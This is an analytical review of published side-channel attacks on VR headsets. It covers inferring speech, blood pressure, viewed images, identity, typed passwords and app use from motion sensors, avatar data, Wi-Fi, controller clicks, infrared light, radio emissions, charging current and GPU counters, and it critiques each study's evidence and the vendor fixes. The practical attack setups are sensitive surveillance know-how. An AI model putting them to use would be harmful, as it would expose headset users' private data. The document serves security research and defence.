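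Accuracy rose to 89% on the newer Quest 3, which has louder speakers closer to the sensor, so the problem may grow as headsets shrink. As a defence, Cayir and colleagues played very low and very high tones through the speakers, mostly outside human hearing. This cut both attackers' accuracy to about 9%, roughly chance. The researchers argued that an attacker would struggle to filter out the tones, but did not report testing this.

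### Blood pressure from the pulse

Researchers had already recovered breathing and heart rates from headset sensors. *BPSniff* (Ye, Mahdad and colleagues, 2025) used a Meta Quest's accelerometer to estimate blood pressure. One model estimates a blood-flow wave from the tiny recoil of each heartbeat, similar to the wave an optical pulse sensor records through the skin. A second model uses the shape and timing of several waves to estimate systolic pressure, the peak as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure, the minimum as it relaxes.

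The researchers tested 37 university students, each time training the models on the other 36, so the attack needed no earlier readings from the victim. Compared with a standard monitor, the mean error was 1.75 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for systolic pressure and 1.34 mmHg for diastolic. These small errors don't show that the attack is accurate, because the formula lets readings that are too high cancel out readings that are too low. Under that formula, a program that gave everyone the group's average blood pressure would have a mean error of zero.

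The spread of the errors is more informative. The standard deviation for systolic pressure was 5.76 mmHg, so about 95% of errors should fall within roughly 11 mmHg of the mean error. The estimates also had a correlation of 0.86 with the true readings, which a program that always guessed the average could not achieve. The headset data therefore contains information about blood pressure, though individual estimates can be quite inaccurate.

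Participants kept as still as they could in these tests. The medical standard that Ye and colleagues cite allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. Their systolic blood pressure estimates exceeded both limits when people played light games such as poker and pool. The estimates were just within them, at 4.96 and 7.87 mmHg, when the researchers trained the models on one day's data and tested them on other days over eight weeks.

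The participants were aged 18 to 41. Ye and colleagues describe them all as having normal blood pressure, although the highest readings were above the common 140/90 threshold for hypertension. The researchers suggest that an attacker could detect chronic illness by training a model on patients' data, but they haven't tested this. They found that the attack needed at least 350 sensor readings a second to meet the medical standard, so limits on sensor access could make it much less accurate.

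### Images and generated "brainwaves"

Ni and colleagues describe BraVeSpy as an attack that reconstructs brain signals from a headset's motion sensors. An accelerometer cannot detect the brain's electrical activity, so the attack relies on an indirect link. In their account, a new image makes the pupils widen or narrow, and the muscles responsible cause slight vibrations around the eyes. The same image changes the brain's electrical activity, which electrodes on the head can record as an electroencephalogram (EEG), so the vibrations and the EEG should be correlated.

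The training data came from 25 volunteers who wore an EEG headband together with a VR headset. A generative model learned to turn the headset's acceleration into a signal resembling the EEG from the same moment. During an attack, the headset measures only acceleration, and the model uses it to predict what the victim's EEG might look like.

A second model, based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, then turned the artificial EEG into a picture. The volunteers had looked at images from 40 categories, such as cats, butterflies and kayaks. The generated picture belonged to the right category 67.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. An attacker might learn that someone was looking at a cat, but not what the cat looked like.

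Accuracy fell to 59.6% when the training and test sessions were at least a week apart. It ranged from 48% to 62% for four new people and was about 52% on two headsets from other manufacturers. These results are still far above chance, so the motion data contains some information about the images.

It is less clear that the information comes from the pupils. Accuracy was 41.0% when the researchers used the acceleration directly and 67.2% when they first generated an EEG from it. They argue that this improvement rules out head movement as the explanation. This doesn't follow, because the model works out the artificial EEG entirely from the acceleration, so the EEG cannot add information about what the victim saw. Training on real EEGs may help the software find useful patterns, but blinks, small head movements or facial reactions could have produced those patterns. Measuring pupil size at the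 same time would have been a more direct test.

The same system was correct 89.3% of the time when identifying which of 50 websites a person had opened, and 80.0% of the time when identifying which of 50 Netflix videos they were watching. It did best with lively content, recognising the video site Twitch every time but Google's plain search page only 70% of the time. *Computer science study reveals potential privacy risk in virtual reality headsets*, the announcement from the lead author's university, KAUST, refers to "brain-related information associated with visual perception". This could be described more plainly as information about what was on the display, and none of the experiments recovered private thoughts.

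### Recognising people by how they move

Ordinary head and hand movements are distinctive enough to identify a person, even without these faint vibrations. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) cites a 1977 study in which people recognised their friends 38% of the time from just the motion of eight objects attached to the body. VR systems usually track only three points, the head and both hands, but software can compare the movements of these points across thousands of people.

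Nair (2023), in *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data*, used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which players swing their controllers to hit approaching blocks. Nair trained a classifier on five minutes of motion from each person. It picked the right person from the entire group 94.33% of the time when given another 100 seconds of their motion, and 73.20% of the time when given ten seconds.

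Removing names from motion data is a weak form of protection because players can be identified by their movements. If a company replaces each name with a random number and shares the recordings, anyone with a few minutes of named motion from one of those players, perhaps from another session of the same game, can train a classifier and search the recordings for a match. Movement is also harder to change than a username, and the same consistency makes movement-based login possible.

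To identify someone this way, an attacker needs motion data already linked to that person's name. Nair's result comes from people performing the same kind of task in the same game, so it doesn't show that an attacker could match a Beat Saber player to a person sitting in a virtual meeting. Even at 94.33% accuracy, the classifier would misidentify about 3,100 of the 55,541 players.

Motion recordings can reveal personal details even when they can't be matched to a known person. Nair surveyed 1,006 VR users and found that models could infer more than 40 attributes from their motion, including details of their background, behaviour and health. In another study, 50 people played an escape-room game that looked ordinary but had puzzles that prompted them to move and respond in revealing ways. The software inferred more than 25 attributes, including height, arm span and age.

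Nair first developed an "incognito mode" that added carefully chosen noise to the motion data to hide details such as height, but then found that a stronger model with enough training data could still identify people. The next attempt, deep motion masking, used a neural network to alter the movements in real time. Nair reports that this prevented the software from linking a person's sessions, and that the altered movements passed as real in a study with 182 people.

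## Typing and activity observed from outside the headset

Researchers have also inferred typed text, device passcodes and the names of open apps without running any software on the victim's headset. They did this either by joining the victim's virtual room or by using equipment near the wearer. Several studies report accuracy above 90%, but the equipment mostly has to be within a few metres, and the virtual-room attacks depend on how the victim types.

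### An avatar's hands

People who work in VR for long periods often prefer a physical keyboard connected wirelessly to the headset. The headset's cameras track the typist's fingers, and the avatar copies their movements. *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* tests whether another user in the same virtual room can work out what the typist wrote from the avatar's hand movements.

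The avatar copies the typist poorly because the backs of the hands partly hide the fingers from the headset's cameras, and tracking gets worse when the fingers move quickly. The attacker also has no labelled recordings of the victim and doesn't know the position or layout of the keyboard. The researchers' software therefore made rough guesses from general knowledge of how people type, and a classifier used those guesses as its training labels. The software detected key presses, worked out which finger made each one, and then estimated which key the finger had hit. The attacker needed to know only what language the victim was typing in.

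Across 15 people, the software recognised an average of 91.3% of the keys, and the rate was between 86% and 98% for 13 of them. By the researchers' measure, the recovered text kept an average of only 71.5% of the original meaning, probably because one wrong letter can spoil a whole word.

If errors were independent, 91.3% accuracy per key would give an attacker about a 48% chance of getting a random eight-character password right on the first guess. A password typed on its own would probably be harder to recover, because the software learns from the victim's typing and eight key presses provide very little data. An attacker who had already watched the same person write several emails would have a much better chance.

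The researchers considered attackers with different levels of access. The most powerful one has the original hand data from the victim's headset or the server. A weaker one has the same data after the system has adapted it to the attacker's viewpoint, and the weakest has only a video of the avatar. In practice, some apps may send the original data to every user and leave each headset to adapt it. An ordinary user of such an app can get the same hand data as the company running the server.

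The attack applies to physical keyboards because headsets can't yet track fingers well enough for people to type on a bare table. The researchers expect that to change and point out that better hand tracking would also make the attack more accurate.

### Movement data in shared apps

The attacker may not need to see the victim's avatar. Su, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Keylogging Attacks in Multi-user VR Applications*, inferred typed text from the movement data that reached the attacker's own copy of an app. Their main target was Rec Room, a social VR app with more than 15 million users, where people type by pointing a handheld controller at a virtual keyboard. The server sends each person's movements to everyone in the room, including users who are facing the other way.

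Rec Room compressed this data and sent 15 updates a second, while VR apps usually draw 60 to 120 frames a second. These updates were still enough to infer text, probably because aiming at a virtual key takes a much larger and slower movement than pressing a real one.

In Rec Room, Su and colleagues identified 97.62% of 22,092 key presses by 20 participants on the first guess. In another test, two people typed at the same time, both out of the attacker's sight, and accuracy was 97.53%. Accuracy was between 98.24% and 99.07% in three other apps, though only three people tested each one. If errors are independent, the Rec Room accuracy would give an attacker about an 82% chance of recovering an entire eight-character password and a 68% chance of recovering a 16-digit card number.

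These are among the best results for any attack on headset typing, and the attacker needs very little access, since anyone can create an account and enter a public room. It is difficult to work out how the app encodes movement, which the attacker must do to interpret the data, but the same work then applies to everyone in the room. The data includes an identifier for each user, so the attacker can separate one person's typing from another's. The identifier can be linked to an account name but not to a real identity.

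Encrypting the connection wouldn't stop this, because the attacker's app is one of the intended recipients and must decrypt the movements to draw the avatars. A lasting fix has to change what the server sends. Rec Room and SteamVR, a platform that many PC-based VR apps use, both produced patches that followed the researchers' suggestions, so the published accuracy applies to the software before those changes.

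### An avatar's eyes

On Apple's Vision Pro, the wearer selects a key by looking at it and pinching finger and thumb together. Apple doesn't give apps the gaze data, but during a video call the headset shows the other callers a "Persona", an animated likeness of the wearer with moving eyes. GAZEploit, an attack published in 2024, inferred what people typed by analysing the Persona's eyes. According to *GAZEleak*, the attack works only while the victim is sharing the Persona.

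*Non-intrusive and Unconstrained Keystroke Inference in VR Platforms via Infrared Side Channel* (Ni, Du and colleagues) compares ten earlier attacks on headset typing. It lists GAZEploit as identifying 38.7% of single characters on the first guess and 85.9% of words within five guesses. The extra guesses and a limited vocabulary raise the second figure, so it is a poor guide to how well the attack would recover a random password.

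Apple responded in July 2024 with visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona while the virtual keyboard is in use. This removes the signal completely but briefly interrupts the Persona for the other callers. It doesn't affect attacks that use another signal, such as software on the headset that infers gaze from the graphics load.

### A head on video

In GAZEleak, the attacker films the wearer from across the room and measures how the head moves as the wearer enters a six-digit passcode by gaze. The head turns slightly towards each digit. Suspending the Persona (the avatar that remote callers see) or hiding its eyes doesn't stop the attack, because the camera records the wearer's real head.

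The pinches are visible and show the attacker when the wearer selects each digit. Five head movements separate the six pinches. A movement to the right suggests that the next digit is further right on the keypad, and a larger movement suggests that it is further away. The software uses these movements to estimate the five steps between digits, then ranks the million possible passcodes by how well they fit.

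The researchers placed a phone camera directly in front of the wearer and recorded each passcode five times. In the main test, the software had no labelled data from the wearer. It identified 10 of 18 passcodes within its first ten guesses, the number of failed attempts the Vision Pro permits. Ten random guesses would have a one in 100,000 chance of including any given passcode.

There were only three participants, however, and the software found all six passcodes for one, four of six for another and none for the third. The third person's real passcode typically ranked about 12,800th out of a million, which is far better than chance but too low to help someone with ten attempts.

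All three participants had co-written the paper and knew what the attack was meant to detect, so they may have moved their heads more or less than usual. The third also kept glancing at the passcode on the display above the keypad instead of memorising it, which would have added head movements unrelated to the keypad. The attack might work better on people entering their own passcodes, who wouldn't need to look at the display, but the researchers would have to test this on people who don't know the attack's purpose.

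Repeated recordings mattered for some people. When the researchers trained the software on the victim's own movements, one recording was typically enough to put all of the first person's passcodes in the top ten. For the second person, one recording typically put only one of six there, while combining all five recordings put three there. Camera quality mattered less. Accuracy held up when the researchers reduced the video to 540 lines or to six frames a second, but fell to about chance at two frames a second.

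A device passcode is useful mainly to someone who can also get hold of the device. The Vision Pro requires the passcode after a restart or a long period of inactivity, even if the wearer normally unlocks it with an iris scan. A stranger in a café might therefore see the wearer enter it once at most. A colleague or housemate has a better chance of filming the wearer entering it several times and picking up the headset later.

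### Wi-Fi reflections

Attackers can also infer what a user types from video of their hands. Ni and colleagues list one such attack that worked from 3 to 6 m away and identified 82.3% of characters, but only 57.0% of words within three guesses. It needs good light and a clear view of the hands. Other researchers have looked for signals that require neither.

In *VR-Spy*, Al Arafat, Guo and Awad used Wi-Fi signals to detect hand movements during typing. Radio waves bounce off a moving hand, so the signal at a receiver changes slightly as the hand aims at each key. The attack doesn't use the data sent over the Wi-Fi network, so encrypting that data doesn't prevent it.

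Ten people typed letters and digits on an Oculus Quest between a router and a small computer that acted as the receiver, placed 50 inches (1.27 m) apart. The software identified 69.75% of the keys on average, from 59.8% for the digit 5 to 76.2% for the digit 9. Random guessing among the 36 keys would be right less than 3% of the time. But at the average accuracy, an attacker would get an entire eight-character password right only about 6% of the time if errors were independent.

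Even that result came from favourable conditions. The researchers kept other moving objects out of the path between the two devices, and the victims used the default keyboard without moving or resizing it. The researchers also trained and tested the classifier on the same ten people.

The Wi-Fi experiment by Al Arafat and colleagues required a transmitter on one side of the victim and a receiver on the other, which is more awkward to arrange than a single camera. This weakens their argument that Wi-Fi is more practical than cameras because the attacker doesn't have to install a camera near the victim. A victim might also prevent the attack unintentionally by sitting in a corner.

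### The click of a controller

A controller's button makes the same sound whichever key the wearer selects, but the controller is in a slightly different place for each key. *Eavesdropping on Controller Acoustic Emanation for Keystroke Inference Attack in Virtual Reality*, by Luo, Nguyen and colleagues, presents Heimdall, an attack that uses these differences in position. A nearby smartphone with modified microphones records the clicks. Software estimates each click's direction, then matches the pattern of directions to the headset's keyboard layout.

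Thirty people took turns as the attacker, with the other 29 as victims. The attacker typed each key several times as a reference, and the software adjusted these measurements to the phone's position during the attack. The victims typed 45 common passwords of four to eight characters, with the phone in seven positions.

Heimdall identified 96.51% of keys with the phone 1 m away. It recovered about 80% of passwords on the first guess, which is the rate expected for six-character passwords if errors on each key are independent. It recovered 85% to 91% within five guesses, depending on password length, and about 95% within 20. Unlike most attacks that use a camera, it also worked from behind the victim. Its accuracy was lowest with the phone to the victim's right, where it identified 92.06% of keys.

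Most of the mistakes came from wrist movements. To get from Q to Z, some people lowered the whole hand, but others just tilted the controller downwards, which made the two clicks come from almost the same place. Microphones can locate a controller but not detect which way it is pointing. Luo and colleagues partly corrected for this by using the time between clicks, since moving to a distant key usually takes longer.

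Accuracy fell to 84.22% at 2.2 m. If errors are independent, that drop reduces the chance of getting an eight-character password right on the first guess from about 75% to 25%. Ni and colleagues also criticise Heimdall for losing accuracy in noisy places, but in the original tests its accuracy was stable in an office and a library with fans running and people talking and walking nearby. Those tests included only five victims, however, and a busy arcade would be louder.

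The choice of headsets is a bigger limitation. Luo and colleagues used Google Daydream, Samsung Gear VR and Oculus Rift, and their participants typed with a single controller. Many people now use two, and the researchers say that typing with both would need a separate, full study. They also assumed that the victim stays in one place while entering a password. Silent buttons would remove the clicks but might not stop every attack that uses sound. He (2025) describes attacks on typing and handwriting in which a device, such as the attacker's phone, emits the sound itself.

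### Infrared light from the controllers

Many VR controllers have a ring of infrared lights that the headset's cameras use to track the hands. These lights also shine into the rest of the room. In an attack called VRecKey, Ni and colleagues used a flat board of 40 infrared sensors to follow the controller's movement across the virtual keyboard. The attack doesn't need a classifier trained on people's typing, because the light's position corresponds fairly directly to a position on the keyboard.

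Twenty-five participants typed on a Meta Quest 2 with the board 2 m in front of them. VRecKey identified 85.8% of single keys on the first guess and 94.2% within three guesses. For words, the rates were 81.7% and 90.5%. Keys at the edges of the keyboard were easier to identify than those in the middle, where a press could trigger several neighbouring sensors.

Ni and colleagues report 99% accuracy for words of fewer than five letters, much higher than the accuracy for single keys would suggest. At 85.8% per key, the chance of getting a four-letter word right would be about 54% if errors were independent. Correcting the spelling with a language model raised the overall first-guess rate by only 5.4 percentage points, so the path between the keys presumably helped too. First-guess accuracy fell for longer words, to 43% at 15 letters. All the words came from an English vocabulary list, so these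 results don't apply to random passwords.

Accuracy for single keys fell from 85.8% at 2 m to 73.0% at 3 m and 52.8% at 4 m, and the sensors picked up nothing beyond 5 m. Turning the board 75 degrees away from the keyboard also lowered accuracy, to 58.8%. Typing with both hands reduced accuracy by about five percentage points.

Despite these limits, the board can be hidden. Placing it behind a window with one-way film or using it in a dark room made almost no difference to the results. Ni and colleagues also put the board 1.5 m behind the victim, who stood facing a reflective surface such as a television or glass wall. They still identified 76.5% of keys from the reflected light.

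Encryption also gave little protection here. When the researchers modified the controllers to encrypt their infrared signals, accuracy for single keys fell only to about 78%, because the lights still have to shine and their position reveals the key. Headsets without infrared controllers, such as the Vision Pro, which uses pinch gestures, don't produce this signal.

### Radio emissions and the names of apps

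Two other physical signals have so far revealed what the headset is doing, but not which keys the wearer presses. The first is the weak radio signal that electronic circuits give off as they switch on and off, which varies with the work they are doing. *VReaves* (Sun, Fang and Li, 2025) used this signal to identify VR apps. Similar emissions from other hardware can expose the design of a neural network.

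The equipment was a radio receiver with a directional antenna, connected to a laptop and placed 1 to 2 m from the headset. The software was tested on recognising 15 apps and, separately, on telling whether the user was entering, configuring, running or leaving an app. Accuracy in both tasks was about 99% on a Meta Quest 3 and almost as high on an HTC Vive XR Elite. It was about 96% from different sides of the headset, including from behind the wearer's head.

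These figures may be too optimistic, because Sun and colleagues cut their recordings into 20-millisecond pieces before dividing them between training and testing. Nearly identical neighbouring pieces of the same recording could therefore have ended up in both sets. A further test with the equipment in a backpack is more reassuring, because the researchers applied the existing software to new measurements and again got about 99%, although the backpack was within 1 m of the headset.

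The attack works less well when several headsets run close together, because their emissions mix. It would therefore be harder to use in a VR arcade or training room than in a living room. The researchers also trained the software separately for each model of headset. The name of an app can still be sensitive, for example if the app provides therapy for a particular condition.

### Current in the charging cable

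A headset draws more current when it does more work, so the current in its charging cable changes with the wearer's activity. In *Breaking Virtual Reality Privacy By Exploiting Information via the Charging Cable*, Guy and Muhammadi measured this current while six people used the device. Their software distinguished five types of app with 97.5% accuracy, and three shopping and search websites with 99.4%.

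Those tests are easier than real use. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the apps and 33% for the websites, while a real victim might open any of thousands of sites. Guy and Muhammadi tested their app classifier on recordings it hadn't seen before, but they don't say in their short summary whether these came from new people. The result is good evidence that the current carries information about the headset's activity, but weak evidence that an attacker could follow a stranger's browsing.

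The attacker must also control or tamper with the cable or the charging point, and the victim must use the headset while it charges. Guy and Muhammadi suggest public charging points as the likely setting. A VR session can easily outlast the battery, which makes this setting more plausible.

### What the attacker has to arrange

The table compares the practical demands of each attack. The distances are those at which the researchers tested it successfully.

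| Signal | Where the attacker or equipment must be | Equipment | What else the attack depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar's hands | In the same virtual room | A VR headset | The victim types on a physical keyboard, in a language the attacker knows |
| Movement data in a shared app | In the same virtual room, even out of sight | A computer running the app | The app sends detailed controller movements, and the attacker has worked out how it encodes them |
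| Avatar's eyes | In a video call with the victim | A device that can record the call | The avatar stays live while the victim types by gaze |
| Head on video | In front of the victim, in the same physical room | A phone camera | The victim's head moves enough, and often the attacker has several recordings |
| Wi-Fi reflections | On both sides of the victim, 1.27 m apart | A router and a receiver | Nothing else moves nearby, and the victim uses the default keyboard |
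| Controller clicks | 1 to 2.2 m away, on any side | A phone with modified microphones | The victim uses one controller and stays in place |
| Infrared light | 2 to 4 m in front, or behind a victim who faces a reflective surface | A board of infrared sensors | The controllers have infrared lights |
| Radio emissions | 1 to 2 m away | A radio receiver, an antenna and a laptop | The attacker can isolate one headset and has already recorded the app |
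| Charging current | On the charging cable | A current sensor | The victim uses the headset while charging, and the attacker has already recorded the activity |

The online attacks can reach far more people than a sensor board, which covers one spot in one room. An attacker at home could enter one public virtual room after another and collect movement data from everyone present. The online attacks are also easier to defend against, because a company can change what its servers send or when an avatar appears. Rec Room, SteamVR and Apple all did so after researchers showed them the problem.

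Software updates can't eliminate the head movements and button clicks that physical attacks exploit. These attacks are limited mainly by distance. Someone using a phone or laptop could notice a stranger's equipment 2 m away, but a person in a VR headset usually can't see the room.

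## What GPU load and performance counters reveal about the user

An attacker can also learn about a headset's wearer by measuring the load on the device's processors. Opening an app, placing a virtual sofa in a room or looking to one side changes this load. Three studies used it to infer apps, objects, gestures and the direction of the wearer's gaze. There is much less evidence that it reveals typing. One study identified single digits, and none recovered a whole password.

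### Measuring one app or the whole headset

An attacker's app can estimate the headset's load from its own frame times and memory use, which change when another program competes for the same hardware. The attacker then works out what the other program was doing from the size and timing of the changes.

A system-wide profiler gives a more direct view because it reports the load on the whole GPU, including the load from the victim's app. An attacker who can read one doesn't need a second app competing for the hardware.

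In the study by Zhang and colleagues, contention caused by a passer-by cut a HoloLens 2 app's frame rate from about 60 to 18 frames per second. This increased the time per frame from about 17 milliseconds (1,000 ÷ 60) to about 56 milliseconds, so the person's arrival added about 39 milliseconds to each frame.

A person half a metre away cut the frame rate from 60 to 18 frames per second, which added about 39 milliseconds to each frame. When someone walked past at 2 m, the rate fell only to 35 frames per second, or about 29 milliseconds per frame, a delay of 12 milliseconds. The nearer person therefore caused more than three times the delay, although the drop in frame rate was less than twice as large. A nearby person fills more of the view, so the headset has a larger shape to map.

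The spy app also contributed to the slowdown by making the HoloLens draw its map of the room, which increased the contention. The headset allowed this without the user's permission. The Quest 2 didn't give apps access to this map, so the researchers couldn't repeat the test there.

Zhang and colleagues used these slowdowns to estimate how far away the passer-by was, with an average error of 10.3 cm. This sounds more precise than it is, because the volunteers walked past at only six set distances from 0.5 to 5 m, most of them a metre apart. A program that picked the right distance nine times in ten, and was a metre out the other time, would also have an average error of 10 cm, but might not be able to tell 2 m from 2.4 m. The headset also lay still on a table in the same room throughout. On a person's head, it would have to update its map as the wearer turned, which would probably make a passer-by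 harder to detect.

### Gestures, commands and typed digits

In their other tests, Zhang and colleagues had the same ten volunteers use a HoloLens 2 and a Quest 2 while a spy app took 60 readings a second in the background. The table gives the best F1 score for each task.

| What the spy app inferred | Number of options | HoloLens 2 | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | 5 | 89.2% | 93.7% |
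| Built-in voice commands | 5 | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Typed digits | 10 | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| App being opened | 12 | 89.3% | Not possible |

Gestures change the load because the headset has to track the hands and draw virtual ones. Touching a virtual object directly required more drawing than selecting it from a distance. With three other apps running, the signal-to-noise ratio for one gesture fell from 10.5 to 6.9, but the researchers consider anything above 1 usable. They based this on only five recordings, and the ratio doesn't show how many gestures the classifier would still have identified.

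The spy app detected the headset's response to a voice command, not the sound of the words. When a volunteer told the HoloLens to start or stop recording, the app's reported memory use peaked at around 780 megabytes, compared with 610 megabytes for a command to open the start menu. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the headset counted memory used for voice commands as the spy app's own. Ordinary conversation that didn't trigger a command would presumably leave no such trace.

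The hand movement for each key also produces its own pattern in the load. While the headset tracks the hand, the spy app gets less processor time and may skip some of its drawing. Other typing attacks use motion-sensor readings, but this one doesn't need access to the sensors.

The volunteers typed single digits, not whole passwords or card numbers. If errors were independent, an attacker with the reported scores would have a 58% chance of getting a six-digit code right on the HoloLens 2 and a 68% chance on the Quest 2. For a 16-digit card number, the chances would fall to about 24% and 36%. These figures also assume that the software can separate each press from the next when someone types at a normal speed. A password with letters would be harder to recover because the classifier would have to distinguish many more keys.

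It is also unclear how well the attack would work on someone whose data was not in the training set, because Zhang and colleagues don't say that they made their 80/20 split between training and test data by person. A random split would put about eight of each person's ten presses of a key into the training set, so the classifier could learn how that person reaches for each key.

The researchers tried five classifiers, whose scores for HoloLens digits ranged from 43% to 91%. A single decision tree, which sorts recordings through a series of yes-or-no tests, scored about 89%. A random forest, which combines the results of many such trees, scored only 52%, although forests usually do better than single trees. With only about 200 test presses per headset, the best of the five scores is probably slightly higher than the same classifier would get on new data. The best scores are still far above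 the 10% expected from guessing, but researchers would need to repeat the attack with new people before treating 91% or 94% as its normal success rate.

The Quest 2 limits background apps, so a spy app could collect readings while someone typed in one of the few approved apps, such as Messenger, but not while they used most others. This is why the researchers could identify app launches only on the HoloLens.

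### Reading the whole headset once a second

Son and colleagues avoided this restriction with an attack called OVRWatcher. The victim installs and opens a malicious app, which starts the profiler built into Meta's headsets. The profiler keeps recording after the app closes, so it can monitor the GPU while the victim uses any other app. It takes only one reading a second, compared with 60 in the earlier study, but each reading can include many different GPU measurements.

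These measurements are informative because a virtual object takes more graphics work to draw when it fills more of the display. Son and colleagues compared one GPU measurement with the number of pixels an object covered. The correlation was 0.99 on a Quest 2 in VR and 0.84 on a Quest 3 showing the object against a view of the real room. Moving an object closer raised the reading, and moving it faster shortened the rise.

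The table shows the best results from the tests that the researchers ran themselves, without outside participants.

| What the attacker tried to identify | Number of options | Random guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps from Meta's store | 100 | 1% | 99.5% |
| Web-based VR apps | 100 | 1% | 99.0% |
| Virtual furniture and household objects | 35 | 3% | 98.1% in an empty virtual scene |
| People in a simulated meeting | 10 (from 0 to 9) | 10% | 100% |

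For the first test, software opened each of the 100 most popular free apps 20 times and recorded 30 seconds of GPU load. Nobody used the apps, so each one probably went through much the same opening sequence every time, which made it easier to recognise than an app partway through a session. A real victim also has to open an app before using it, and the opening sequence would often be similar. The result is therefore good evidence that an attacker could recognise a known app as it starts.

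The 99% figure for web-based apps comes from 100 pages that all used WebXR, 44 of which were demonstrations of its features. The classifier could recognise the pages even while they were still in a flat browser window. But such pages put a much heavier load on the GPU than a page of text does, so the figure doesn't show that the attack could identify which news site or bank someone was visiting.

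The 35 virtual objects ranged from beds and sofas to lamps and toasters. Software moved each one across the view at set speeds and distances. Accuracy stayed above 95% even in the hardest of the four scenes, a virtual living room that already contained furniture. Real rooms were easier because the headset shows them through its cameras and the GPU draws only the virtual object.

The attack recognises particular digital models, and an attacker would need recordings of them in advance. Getting them could be easy for a public shopping app, since anyone can open the catalogue, but it would be much harder for a model that only the victim has, such as a company's unreleased product design.

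In the meeting test, avatars appeared one at a time, five seconds apart, some partly behind others. Each new arrival changed the load by a noticeable step, and the classifier always got the number right. But the test used only ten recordings for each group size, and the researchers had built the scenes themselves from ready-made avatars, keeping all of them within view. In a real meeting app, people move around, and someone standing behind the wearer may add little to the GPU's work, so the simulation doesn't show that the attack could count people in an actual meeting.

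Changing the headset affected the results less. In tests across different Quest models, accuracy was 95.8% for apps, about 97% for web-based apps and 93% for objects, so an attacker might not need separate training data for each headset model.

### Six people and five pieces of furniture

Son and colleagues also tested OVRWatcher on real users, and accuracy was lower even though the task had fewer options. Six volunteers used Meta's Layout app on a Quest 3S to place virtual furniture in a real room. The classifier had to distinguish between a chair, sofa, table, desk and bed, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

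The often-quoted accuracy of "up to 88%" comes from the simpler of two tasks, in which volunteers pressed a button to make an item appear for five seconds, then made it disappear. The figure is an average of five rounds of testing, each holding back a different fifth of the recordings. When the researchers ran only one such round, the best result was 83%.

The other task was closer to how people use the app. Volunteers chose an item from a menu, dragged it into view and later dragged it away. The best accuracy was 81% in the single test and 80% across the five rounds. This task had only about 150 recordings, so the single test would have used about 30. With so few, the true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

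For all of these figures, recordings of the same person could appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers trained the classifier on five people and tested it on the sixth, accuracy fell to 72%, still more than three times the rate expected from guessing. This figure is the most useful for judging the risk to a stranger because it comes from a real app and a person who wasn't in the training data.

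Moving from scripted tests to real people raised the error rate from about 2% to 28%, even though the number of objects fell from 35 to five. Volunteers turned their heads, moved the cursor and pressed buttons early or late, all of which changed the GPU's load or its timing. Son and colleagues expect a larger and more varied training set to improve the result. That seems likely, but six people from one university are too few to show by how much. The fall in accuracy from 88% or less to 72% also suggests that the earlier digit results from Zhang and colleagues might be worse for new people, if that study also had the same people in its training and test sets.

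### Why one reading a second was enough

Taking readings less often had seemed a promising defence. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the sampling rate in their gesture test, accuracy dropped significantly, though some signal remained. Son and colleagues report that the attack was less than 40% accurate with fewer than ten readings a second. They also cite an attack on ordinary computers that recovered both browsing activity and details of neural networks. Its accuracy at identifying websites fell below 40% at two readings a second.

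How often an attacker needs to take readings depends on how long the activity lasts. OVRWatcher took one reading a second, each with 30 different measurements, so 30 seconds of an app opening gave its classifier about 900 numbers. A key press that lasts half a second gives 30 readings at the faster rate used by Zhang and colleagues, but one or none at one reading a second. If someone presses two keys within the same second, the attacker may have only one reading for both.

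The same limit applies to fast-moving objects. In the tests with virtual furniture, accuracy fell by roughly 25% when objects close to the viewer moved at 50 m/s. It fell by only 4% at the greatest distance, because a distant object takes longer to cross the view. Son and colleagues acknowledge that objects that cross the view in under a second may go undetected.

OVRWatcher did not recover passwords, and the researchers didn't test it on typing. It takes one reading a second, which would make it poor at distinguishing keys. The attack might reveal that someone had opened a particular app or was looking at beds, which could help an attacker write a more convincing scam message.

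Son and colleagues are right that lowering the profiler's sampling rate does not, by itself, protect activities that last several seconds. But their conclusion that their results invalidate this defence is too broad, because their experiments don't show that it would fail to protect typing or quick gestures. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that slower sampling would help in those cases.

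OVRWatcher read detailed figures for the whole GPU, while the app built by Zhang and colleagues could measure only its own performance. An app limited to its own frame times might not be able to identify 100 other apps from one reading a second. Reducing both the detail and the rate of the readings could therefore protect users more than reducing the rate alone.

### Developer mode and Meta's response

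The main doubt about OVRWatcher is whether it would run on an ordinary user's headset. Son and colleagues say it needs no special privileges, but they installed their malicious app with the headset in developer mode, which allows apps from outside the official store. Developers need this setting, and some enthusiasts use it to try unofficial games, but people who only install apps from the store have no reason to turn it on.

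The researchers argue that a store app could do the same thing by including a copy of the profiler. They point out that Meta's store already carries an app with access to performance data. However, that app is Meta's own OVR Metrics Tool, so it doesn't show that Meta would approve a game that secretly recorded GPU load. The experiments establish that the readings reveal a lot about the user, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could collect those readings from large numbers of customers.

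Son and colleagues reported the problem on 15 January 2025. In March, Meta confirmed that ordinary apps could read basic GPU performance counters and paid the researchers a bounty. The main tests, however, combined as many as 30 detailed measurements. Several of these were each enough to identify apps more than 90% of the time, but Meta's confirmation doesn't establish that ordinary apps could read them.

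By June 2025, according to Son and colleagues, Meta had restricted developer mode to members of verified developer organisations. The January 2025 version of Meta's *Developer verification policy* already required developers to verify their accounts and organisations. They could verify an account with a payment method or two-factor authentication, which wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

Son and colleagues say that the change makes misuse harder but doesn't directly prevent it. It may help more by reducing the number of people who use developer mode, and therefore the number of potential victims, because the headset attacked in their experiments was in that mode. It wouldn't help against a malicious app that could start the profiler without developer mode.

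Meta's *Verify your organization*, updated in August 2026, still requires organisations to verify an administrator's identity or the business itself before they can publish or update an app. These checks make it easier to trace a malicious developer, but they don't change what an installed app can measure.

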